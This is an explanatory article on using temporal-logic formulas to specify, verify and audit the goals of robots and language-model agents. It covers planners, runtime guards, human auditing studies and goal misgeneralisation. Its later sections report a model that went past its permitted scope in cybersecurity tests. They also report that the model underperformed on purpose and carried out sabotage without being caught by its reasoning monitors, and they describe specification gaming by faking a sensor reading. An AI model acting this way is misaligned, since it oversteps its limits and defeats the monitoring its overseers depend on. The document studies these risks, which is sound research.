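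Two design choices are meant to keep errors independent. The mission writer and the formula writer compare only the number of tasks they found, because sharing more made them influence each other, and the judge is a model from a different company. But the same model writes both the mission and the formula, and it may misread an instruction the same way twice.

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. Claude had the dimensions, but the mission would have taken the robot out of the field. The results table lists a farmer's mission with a 300-foot row, apparently this one, as succeeding in all five attempts without a conflict. The formulas covered the order of the tasks, and nobody had added a rule about staying in the field. The system excludes the operator "always", but a formula such as `in_field U mission_done` could still express the rule.

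*VerifyLLM* has a similar aim but proves nothing about the plan. In this system, by Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), a language model translates the task into LTL, and Spot checks only the formula's syntax. The language model then reads the plan a few actions at a time, together with the names of the formula's propositions, and decides whether to delete, move or add an action. The temporal operators play no part in that decision. In the example of making tea, the formula is

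`F heat_water AND F add_tea AND F serve`

which is true even if the robot serves the tea before heating the water.

Grigorev and colleagues tested VerifyLLM on plans for household tasks, comparing each result with a single reference plan, so some of the errors they counted may be harmless differences. With Claude as the reviewer, ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, while missing actions hardly changed, falling from 10.3 to 10.2. Without the translation into LTL, ordering errors still fell to 9.8, so almost all the improvement came from the language model's own judgement. Users should therefore treat VerifyLLM's verification of a plan as a second opinion.

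### Rules for agents that use software tools

Grounding is often easier in software than in a house. A tool call has a name and arguments, and a log records the result, so a program can tell whether an agent looked up a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system called Agent-C. One of its rules lets the agent retrieve an order only after identifying the user, who must own that order. An automatic solver checks each proposed call against the history and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule.

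| Model | Obeyed the rules, alone | Obeyed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed tasks, alone | Completed tasks, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The design should produce perfect obedience if the test applies the same rules as the solver. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, since blocking could easily have left the agents stuck. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also complied with the policy. Even with perfect obedience, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 25% of its tasks and GPT-5 about 29%.

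Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, add advice to the blocking. MENTOR enforces procedures from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel. One rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance:

`NOT (booked_train OR booked_flight) W checked_distance`

This has the same form as the kitchen rule. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual once, and a program converts the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. The environment's moves are the possible results of each call, so the program can find calls that make a later violation unavoidable, like the robot's step onto the patio. It also finds calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. MENTOR refuses the unsafe calls, suggests useful ones, and normally does not let the agent stop while a duty remains. When guards only refused calls, the agents often repeated the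 same blocked call.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent would complete the same task correctly five times in a row. This test is strict because an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would pass it only 59% of the time if the runs were independent.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
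| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Both models also improved by 14 points in a fourth domain. The standard errors are five to eight points, so some of the smaller gains, such as Haiku's in retail, could be due to chance.

These scores stay well below 100% partly because the prompt version of MENTOR used here can block a call but cannot make the agent follow its suggestions. The formulas may also be wrong. During translation, one language model writes test cases from the manual and another revises the formulas until they agree with those cases. Anand and colleagues say this does not prove the formulas capture every requirement. A language model also converts the task description and any free-text results into labels, which brings back the grounding problem. Compliance dropped when weaker models did the translation, and small open models without special training were poor at labelling.

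### Reassurance and diagnosis

Critics can object that such guarantees give people more confidence than the proof justifies. An exact search seldom makes a logical mistake, so the proof covers the part of the system that was least likely to fail. Zuzuárregui and Carpin write that their system lets non-specialists "be sure their requests are being satisfied appropriately", but the farmer with the 300-foot row had no good reason to be sure of that.

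Defenders reply that the assumptions are separate claims, so people can test each one and can trace a failure to its source. Suppose someone finds wheel marks on the wet kitchen floor. If the engineer has kept the formula, the plan, the labels and a video, the search is short:

1. If the formula has no kitchen rule, the translation was wrong.
2. If the rule is there and the labels satisfy it, the video will show where the labels were wrong, so the fault lies in the grounding.
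3. If the labels show a violation and the robot left its planned route, the control failed.
4. If the labels show a violation and the robot kept to its route, the model was wrong, perhaps because the map put the kitchen door in the wrong place.

With an end-to-end policy, the engineer would have the instruction, the video and the network's weights, but no intermediate record to compare them with. A monitor would add labels and a formula, but these would not show why the network chose that route.

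Xiao and colleagues build part of this diagnosis into the monitor. Each of their contracts has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet when the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee may be that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a fault by the agent. For the book errand, a contract could include the assumption that the moisture sensor is responding, but not the assumption that the formula matches the person's wishes, because no detector can test that.

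The UC Merced system shows another limit. When its language models disagreed, nothing in the formula or the mission showed which was wrong, so Zuzuárregui and Carpin had the system first assume the error was in the formula. Finding the source of the error requires independent evidence, such as a video or the person's account of what they wanted.

The defenders are right about diagnosis when engineers keep those records, but that does not justify telling a householder that the robot is "guaranteed" to do as asked. It would be honest to promise only that the robot will not plan a route through the kitchen until the sensor has reported a dry floor, and to add that it may still end up there if the map is wrong or the wheels slip.

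## Can people audit a formula?

Until recently, almost nobody had tested engineers' common claim that people can check a temporal logic formula because its meaning is exact. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable. Three of the papers cited social science, and none had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a formula. When researchers did test whether people could interpret formulas, the results were poor.

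### Will this formula always win?

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. Each participant saw the map of a capture-the-flag game and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stood still. The participant had to decide whether the formula guaranteed a win:

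`for every trajectory τ: if τ satisfies φ, then τ wins the game`

Participants could answer that the formula was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could have expected about 50%.

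Participants tended to err towards approval. They judged most valid formulas correctly, but were wrong more often than right when a formula allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Approving a bad formula is the worse mistake for an auditor because it lets the robot act on that formula, whereas an auditor who rejects a good one can ask for another.

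People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about as confident when wrong as when right. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the formula was safe to use.

Siu and colleagues also presented some cases as the raw formula, some as English text with one proposition per line, and some as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty, since the text version had none.

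### Making people show their work

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge formulas better if they have to construct examples first. The 55 participants played a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten formulas as valid or invalid.

Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the map before answering. Calling a formula valid required three winning paths that it allowed, and calling it invalid required one losing path that it allowed. For one of these groups, a monitor rejected any path that broke the formula.

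| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the formula without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between groups were not significant. The comparison leaves out eight people who gave up and four who did the test while thinking aloud, so each group had only 13 to 15 members. The five-point gap between the first and last groups has a rough 95% margin of plus or minus 11 points. Drawing paths took about twice as long, and the benefit could be anywhere from −6 to 16 points.

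The paths people drew may explain why drawing them did not help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the formula. But when the formula was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Their three winning paths showed only that winning was possible. To show that the formula was invalid, they needed just one losing path that satisfied it. One participant's better strategy was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and ask whether the formula would stop it.

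The 65% here and the 45% in the first study are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 50% with two answers and 33% with three. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly, they knew it about 18% of the time in the first study and 30% in the second. This adjustment is crude, because participants in the first study did not guess evenly. The games also differed, and the formulas in the second study were longer (43 to 97 symbols, compared with 17 to 49). Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid formulas, so the bias towards approval may depend on how researchers set up the task.

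### What trained readers get wrong

Participants in both experiments judged whole formulas, so the results provide little evidence about which operators people misread. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked smaller questions about LTL. Their project began when two of them attended a robotics talk whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

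They tested 57 students taking an applied logic course, then 29 researchers who had met LTL before, then 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described a panel of coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. The three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when translating English into LTL. People therefore read formulas better than they write them, which is some support for letting software write the formula and a person check it.

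The table shows the main misconceptions, with household examples in place of the lights.

| Misconception | Formula | What the reader thinks it means | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak until | `NOT in_kitchen U floor_dry` | The floor may stay wet for ever | The floor must be dry at some moment |
| Exclusive until | `NOT in_kitchen U floor_dry` | The robot must be in the kitchen once the floor is dry | The robot may stay out |
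| Implicit "always" | `NOT in_kitchen` | The robot never enters the kitchen | The robot is outside the kitchen at the first moment |
| Implicit "eventually" | `book_on_sofa` | The book reaches the sofa at some point | The book is on the sofa at the first moment |
| Wrong moment | `G(doorbell -> stopped)` | The robot stops one moment after the bell | The robot is stationary at the same moment as the bell |
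| Eager "eventually" | `F(in_kitchen AND X G NOT in_kitchen)` | The robot is in the kitchen for exactly one moment | The robot may be there any number of times before the last |

Weak until was the most common error when people read formulas. Half of the first group of students, nine of the 11 students who thought aloud, and two of the researchers made it. A reader with this misconception would approve the U version of the kitchen rule. The last misconception appeared when people wrote formulas, including in four of the researchers' answers.

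Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of this study in which people decided whether a trace satisfied a formula. These participants were more accurate than those in Siu and colleagues' own experiment, perhaps because they had training and each question had only two answers. But they too seemed to find it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

### What the experiments leave open

The capture-the-flag tasks are harder than much of what a householder would have to check. Participants had to work out every path a formula allowed on a map and whether each path would win. Someone who asks for a red book has to decide whether a 14-token formula matches what they just said. Greenman and colleagues used short formulas, but their readers had studied LTL. None of the three studies gave short, everyday formulas to untrained people.

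The nearest evidence comes from Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, a system for searching video clips of a learned driving agent. The user fills in menus for how the clip should start and end, and may add a condition on what happens in between. A program turns the choices into a formula and finds clips that satisfy it. If the user asks for condition `c` to hold throughout, for instance, the formula is

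`start AND c AND X(c U end)`

Forty people without training in logic had about ten minutes of instruction and then answered six questions, each with four options. On four of the questions, about 90% of them answered correctly. Most of the errors came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The kitchen rule is also a condition on the middle, so the result is less reassuring for the book errand than the 90% figure alone would be. The participants also never had to read the formula itself, and they were matching descriptions rather than looking for loopholes.

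The capture-the-flag studies also did not compare formulas with the alternatives. An accuracy of 65% is too low for safety checks, but nobody knows whether the same people would do better with a plan in plain English, a video of the robot or a simulator. Reading the weights of a neural policy would presumably be hopeless. The results are evidence against the claim that people can easily validate formulas, but a formula may still be easier to audit than a network.

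The auditors also worked without software, apart from the monitor that checked their own paths. A program could have answered every question in both games, because the researchers had written down exactly what counts as winning. That rule stood in for wishes that people cannot easily write down, such as a task done "safely". With a real wish, a program could still find cases, but a person would have to judge them. Professional auditors would also know the robot and have more than one session to practise. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers and compliance officers, whose work already involves finding cases that obey the rules but defeat their purpose.

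### Showing the right trace

Most people would find a story about a robot easier to judge than a formula. A program can generate such stories by searching for traces that satisfy the formula and traces that violate it, but choosing which ones to show is difficult. Four propositions over four moments give 2^16 = 65,536 possible traces. Two versions of the book formula, one with W in the kitchen rule and one with U, disagree only when the robot delivers the book and stays out of the kitchen while the floor stays wet throughout. This happens in 208 of those traces, so a trace picked at random would expose the difference about once in 315 tries.

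A program can find one of the 208 directly by searching for a trace that satisfies

`(φ_1 AND NOT φ_2) OR (φ_2 AND NOT φ_1)`

where `φ_1` and `φ_2` are the two versions. It can then ask: "The robot put the book on the sofa and never entered the kitchen. The floor never dried. Is that all right?" If the person says yes, W is the right operator, and the person has found this out without knowing what W means.

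*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds a method around such questions. In its example, the user accepts a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects a run in which both happen at once. The user also hints that a delivery should follow a pickup, which becomes `G(pickup -> F deliver)`. The learner proposes a stricter formula, compares it with another candidate and queries the user about a run with two pickups before the delivery. The user rejects that run, which rules out the proposed formula.

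The method assumes that the user knows the intended behaviour and answers accordingly. It also depends on which candidate formulas the program considers. If they all lack the kitchen rule, the traces on which they disagree will not reveal that it is missing.

To counter the bias towards approval, Siu and colleagues propose showing people several formulas and asking which is right, so that they can't just answer "yes". Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people edge cases, and point out that STL's margins can help to find them. People are more likely to object to a path that passes just outside the forbidden distance from a vase than to one that stays in the next room. Both proposals address weaknesses seen in the experiments, but neither team tested its proposal on people.

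### Saying it back in English

Translating the formula back into English can also help people check it. LIMP does this before the robot moves. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) say in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* that the aim is to let non-experts do the checking.

Quartey gives a sample dialogue for the instruction "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it". LIMP first lists the objects it extracted, the toy and the whiteboard in front of the toy, and asks whether the list matches the user's intention. It then lists four subgoals: be near the toy, pick it up, be near the whiteboard, and release the toy there. The first three also include what should not have happened yet. If the user explains a mistake, GPT-4 receives the explanation and writes a new formula.

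Quartey reports that these corrections raised the share of successful plans within a few turns of dialogue. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can repair a formula when somebody points out the error, but weaker evidence about how often an untrained user would notice the error, which the capture-the-flag studies tried to measure. The dialogue also covers only the instruction. Users can inspect LIMP's three-dimensional map for mistakes in recognising objects, but they cannot correct the vision model by conversation.

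A fixed program translates the automaton's transitions into LIMP's English description, so the wording depends on the formula and not on a language model's interpretation of the request. But a list of subgoals describes only one way to complete the task, which can make the formula look stricter than it is. For example, `F(kitchen AND F fridge)` allows an extra fridge visit before the kitchen, but the list would not show it.

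Literal paraphrase can also bring back an ambiguity of English. Both U and W become "until", so a reader can't tell whether the floor has to dry. A useful paraphrase of U would add "and the floor must dry at some point". Greenman and colleagues found the same problem when students translated formulas into English. A student could translate `Red U Green` as "Red is on until Green is on" and get full marks without understanding the operator. Siu and colleagues found that people liked the English version best but were not measurably better at judging it, which is another reason for caution.

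Other tools give the reader more than a sentence. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses. It also discusses ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline, which could show the scope of each rule. The explanations are riskier, because a model that misread the requirement may give an explanation that matches its misreading rather than the formula it wrote, and a fluent explanation could make the reader more inclined to approve the formula.

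### Checks that need no reader

A program can detect some faults in a formula without knowing what the user wanted. For example, it can test for contradiction by searching for a trace that satisfies the formula. If there is none, as with `F book_on_sofa AND G NOT book_on_sofa`, the formula cannot be right.

A second check is for vacuous parts, which have no effect on the formula's truth. One simple version replaces a part with "true", then with "false", and tests whether the two resulting formulas are equivalent. This would have caught the VLTL-Bench reference formula `photo U G F red`, where the photograph requirement makes no difference. A related test checks whether a rule ever applied to the robot's behaviour. For example, the rule "whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it carries a mop" is true of a robot that never enters the kitchen, and an engineer may want to know when this happens.

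These checks are exact, and people need them even for short formulas. Under the usual definition of U, `G(Red) U (NOT Red)`, a common student error, is true whenever the light is off at the first moment, because the "until" then ends immediately. Greenman and colleagues describe the formula as unsatisfiable. A solver would at once return a trace that satisfies it, and an equivalence check would show that it means only `NOT Red`.

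Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. The wrong translations of the book errand described earlier are neither contradictory nor vacuous, even the one that drops the kitchen rule. A program can reject faulty formulas that nobody could have meant, but a person still has to find the plausible ones.

### Language models as readers

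A language model might do some of this reading instead. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) tests whether a model can write a trace that satisfies a given LTL formula. One example in the prompt is `NOT (true U NOT c)`, a roundabout way of writing `G c`, so the trace must have `c` at every moment. A program can mark the answers exactly, so this is a clean test of whether a model understands the operators.

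It does not test auditing, though, because finding a satisfying trace resembles what Hurley and colleagues' participants did when they drew three winning paths and approved a bad formula. An auditor has to find a trace that satisfies the formula but that the person would object to. Exact solvers already produce satisfying traces reliably, so a language model would be more useful for predicting the objection. A strong model can recognize that people would object if a robot delivered a book and then carried it off again, and it can check hundreds of traces without fatigue. Its main disadvantage is that it may misinterpret the request in the same way as the model that wrote the formula, and then it would not flag the trace.

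## What is an inspectable goal worth for alignment?

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. A skilled agent can still fail at this, for example by carrying the book quickly and smoothly to the wrong room. If people can read the agent's goal before it acts, they can catch such an error early, provided the goal they read is the one that produces the agent's behaviour.

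### What people can do with a readable goal

If a householder sees that the formula for the book errand lacks the kitchen rule, `NOT in_kitchen W floor_dry`, they can add it before the robot moves. Early correction matters most when nobody can undo the action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

A company that runs 10,000 robots can also store every formula next to the sentence it came from. A program could then find every request that contains "keep out" but has no rule in its formula about a place to avoid. A translator that drops a rule once will probably drop it again in similar sentences, so one search might expose hundreds of errors.

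The same records help to assign responsibility, because they show whether the translator made a mistake or the detectors, map or motors failed. If the householder approved a formula that left out the kitchen rule, the company may claim that she accepted the risk. That claim would be weak, because people in experiments often approved formulas that allowed the wrong outcome. Asking untrained users to approve formulas could shift blame onto them without giving them real control.

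### Does the displayed formula govern behaviour?

One test is to edit the formula and see what changes. The table applies this test to five arrangements, ordered from the tightest link to the loosest.

| Arrangement | Effect of deleting the kitchen rule | What an auditor may infer from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A planner acts only to satisfy the formula | The next plan may cross the wet floor | What the planner is searching for, given its labels and its model of the house |
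| A guard blocks violations | The guard no longer stops the robot at the kitchen door | What the agent cannot do while the guard works, but not what it is trying to do |
| A policy takes the formula as input | The route may or may not change | Only what tests with edited formulas have shown |
| Developers trained the policy on a reward machine | Nothing, until they train it again | What the developers rewarded |
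| A model writes an explanation afterwards | Nothing | Very little |

Even with a planner, the formula may be only part of the goal. Many plans can satisfy it, and the planner chooses among them by minimizing some quantity, such as distance or time. An auditor who reads only the formula doesn't know whether the robot will go out of its way to avoid a sleeping child.

An auditor can learn more about an agent from the actions a guard blocks than from the rule the guard enforces. If a guard blocks 40 attempts by a software agent to contact the same outside server in an hour, the auditor learns that something keeps directing the agent there. A report that listed only violations would omit these attempts, because the run still satisfies the rule.

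Auditors should use paired tests for a policy that takes a formula as input. For example, they can run the robot in 100 scenes with the kitchen rule and in the same 100 without it. The kitchen should be the shorter route in these scenes, since otherwise the robot might take the hall in both cases. If the route changes in 95 scenes, the rule affects behaviour in scenes like those, but the test doesn't show whether the other clauses do. Auditors shouldn't infer more than this, since TL-VLA satisfied fewer than one in five new formulas on its first attempt.

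A policy trained on a reward machine may receive the machine's current state as an input. If it does, an auditor can switch the state from `1-on` to `1-off` and see whether the robot starts to use the kitchen. This tests whether the policy responds to the state, but not whether it learned the goal that the rewards were meant to teach.

An explanation written after an action cannot have caused that action. It may still be accurate, but an auditor needs other evidence to know. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI found this unreleased model less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done during a task. An auditor can check a model's account of its actions against a log of tool calls, but it is harder to catch a false account of why the model took them.

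Some systems produce a report together with the action, which is better than explaining the action afterwards. Quartey trains robot skills that generate the next few movements along with a forecast of which propositions will become true. To test whether the forecast matches what the movements do, he has the robot carry them out and compares the forecast with the simulator's true values at each step. The forecasts matched almost perfectly and were much more accurate than guesses based on how often each proposition is true.

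Producing both together did not always improve the forecasts. On two simulated kitchen and coffee tasks, one version scored 0.93 on F1 (a measure of how well the predicted propositions match the true ones), against 0.92 for a pair of separate networks. Another version scored 0.89 against 0.95. Even a perfect forecast describes the effects of a robot's actions, which may not be its goal. A robot that correctly predicts `book_on_sofa` might be trying to reach the end of the hall, where the sofa happens to stand.

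### How a correct specification can train the wrong goal

That last possibility is an instance of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. Both can happen in the same system. Checking a formula against a request can reveal misspecification but not misgeneralisation.

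Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, their agent earned a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In temporal logic, the task is `F coin`. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

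*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task is even closer to a temporal logic formula. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. During training, a partner bot always visited them in the right order. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

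The table sets out these cases and three others from the two papers. In every case the reward was correct.

| Task | What training always or nearly always included | What the agent did when that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | The coin at the end of the level | Ran to the end of the level |
| Reach the cheese in a maze | The cheese in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
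| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Collected every key before opening the remaining chests |
| Visit spheres in order | A partner who used the right order | Followed a partner who used the wrong order |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Monsters nearby, in episodes of 25 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |

It takes some care to say that such an agent "has" the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run `τ`. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward `R`, and the other treats it as a device, a policy that optimises nothing:

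`p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)`

`p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)`

If the agent explanation fits the runs better on average but the reward is low, the result is called goal misgeneralisation. The probability of each candidate goal is then proportional to `p(τ | R) η(R)`, where `η` is the prior probability of each reward or device.

This formula also shows why more training runs may not help an auditor. Suppose the sofa stands at the end of the hall in every training home, and an auditor considers "take the book to the sofa" and "take the book to the end of the hall" equally likely as goals. Both goals predict every training run equally well, so the odds are still 1:1 after a million runs. Then someone moves the sofa, and the robot walks to the end of the hall. If the probability of this behavior is 0.9 under the second goal and 0.05 under the first, this single run lowers the probability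 of the sofa goal from 50% to about 5%.

The test would still leave other explanations open. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their CoinRun agent was moving right or towards a tall wall, and needed further experiments to favour the first. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal. A goal in this sense is a summary of behaviour that helps predict what the agent will do next.

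More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. The apple collector behaved properly after training on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough to include periods without monsters. But developers have to know which coincidence to remove from the training data. In the maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area.

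*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a training objective that depends less on such luck. A policy's regret in an environment is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward the policy earns. The paper's objective minimises the largest regret across environments, whereas ordinary training maximises the average reward.

Suppose the sofa is at the end of the hall in 98% of training homes, and a successful delivery earns a reward of 1. A robot that always goes to the end of the hall averages at least 0.98. If training stops within 0.05 of the best average, it can end with this policy. But the policy's regret is 1 in the other 2% of homes, so a limit of 0.05 on the largest regret would exclude it. In grid-world tests, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they did not always find the policy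 they were designed to find. They also can't help if no training home distinguishes going to the sofa from going to the end of the hall.

Before deploying an agent, developers would like to predict which goal it will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem and tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. According to the paper, researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final behavior. Modern agents usually go through several stages, so the last stage's objective is a poor guide to their goal.

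A planner that uses the formula at run time avoids one form of the problem, because it checks `book_on_sofa` anew in each house. But its sofa detector may misgeneralise instead if it was trained on photographs in which sofas always stood against the far wall. An auditor can still test the detector on a thousand pictures of sofas and measure its errors without running the robot. A policy that maps images directly to movements has no separate part that can be tested this way.

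### Obeying the letter of the formula

A readable goal can also be too literal. Someone who asks for a book assumes that the robot won't throw it, pull it out of a reader's hands or put it down on a pet, but the book formula rules out none of these. A planner that minimises time may throw the book if its model predicts that it will land on the sofa. A language model that receives the original sentence would probably take these unstated assumptions into account.

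A strong optimiser could also satisfy the formula by manipulating the labels. If an engineer defined `floor_dry` as a reading from a moisture sensor, and the planner's model includes a fan heater, the fastest valid plan may be to warm the sensor and drive across the wet tiles. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, because the flaw is in the designers' specification and not in the planner's logic.

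One reply is that the translator can write common sense into the formula. Quartey's prompt for LIMP restricts the language model to objects in the instruction, but allows it to add plausible ones when the context requires them. In one example in the prompt, the robot has to fetch two beers, one at a time, from a table behind the fridge and take them to the couch. The matching formula has eight steps, including a second trip to the table, which the speaker never mentioned. An end-to-end policy might make the same inference, but a person can read it in the formula and object. However, the same freedom lets the translator invent requirements that nobody wanted.

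Writing everything down is impossible, however. Quartey points out that a fact, such as whether the surface under an object is stable, can matter to a task even if the instruction doesn't mention it. He suggests testing robots on tasks from which researchers have deliberately left out something relevant, to see whether the robots detect that their description of the world is inadequate. He leaves open how to build a robot that would pass.

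Language models can also act on a narrow, literal reading of instructions, even when they have a good grasp of what people mean. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

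The objection holds if a formula is the whole goal, because no list of propositions will contain everything a considerate person would take into account. It is much weaker if the formula is only a minimum requirement and a language model chooses among the plans that satisfy it, rejecting the one that throws the book.

### Reading the agent's reasoning instead

Many language-model agents write out steps in ordinary language before they act. People can also inspect this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, without translating it into logic. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that monitoring it is a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety, since changes in training or architecture could remove it.

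A year later, OpenAI reported signs of that fragility in GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

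These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But that comparison depends on how well the monitors work, and a model that reveals less may receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

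Architecture may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until no human could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

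A formula that drives a planner does not have this weakness. Its meaning stays the same however capable the translator becomes, and the planner has no other goal that could be hidden. This holds only if a separate planner carries out the formula. If Astra wrote the formula and then carried out the task itself, the formula would be just more text, and Astra could write it while doing something else.

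Written reasoning can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. In the AISI tests, a displayed goal of "attack only the listed targets" would have looked correct, but the reasoning showed that the model had recognised the limit and gone past it. A program that compared connection logs with the target list could have detected the breach more reliably, but it could not have shown whether the breach was deliberate or a misunderstanding.

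### Looking inside the network

Most of the robot policies discussed here don't write out their reasoning, so an auditor who wants to see more than their movements has to examine the network's internal activations. Hong Lu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on OpenVLA's hidden-layer activations during pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO. At most layers, the probes identified with more than 90% accuracy which object relations and action states held.

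That is useful for monitoring, since it could supply labels such as `holding_book` without a separate detector. But representing where things are is different from representing where the robot is trying to put them. A probe may also find information that the policy never uses. Where LIBERO has only one task per scene, a probe trained to name the task could succeed just by recognising the scene.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, because it is another form of the edit test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon and colleagues found internal directions linked to ideas such as speed and direction of movement. Strengthening them changed how OpenVLA and π0 moved, in simulation and on a real arm. The policies therefore use these features, but "fast" and "up" only describe how a robot moves. To learn about a goal, an auditor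 would need to find and alter something like "on the sofa".

A network may also contain more than one candidate for its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with an actor, which chooses movements, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic learned to value a location at the end of the level, while the actor learned to move right. An auditor who read the goal from the critic would have been wrong about the actor, even in a small game where the researchers knew the true reward.

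### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to use formal goals for much more than guiding household robots. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

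The book robot's map, formula and planner are small versions of all three. Systems that check an agent's tool calls against a shop's rules also come close to the proposal, because the software defines every relevant event. People disagree about whether the approach extends to systems in open settings, where there are no ready-made propositions for expressing a requirement such as "do no serious harm".

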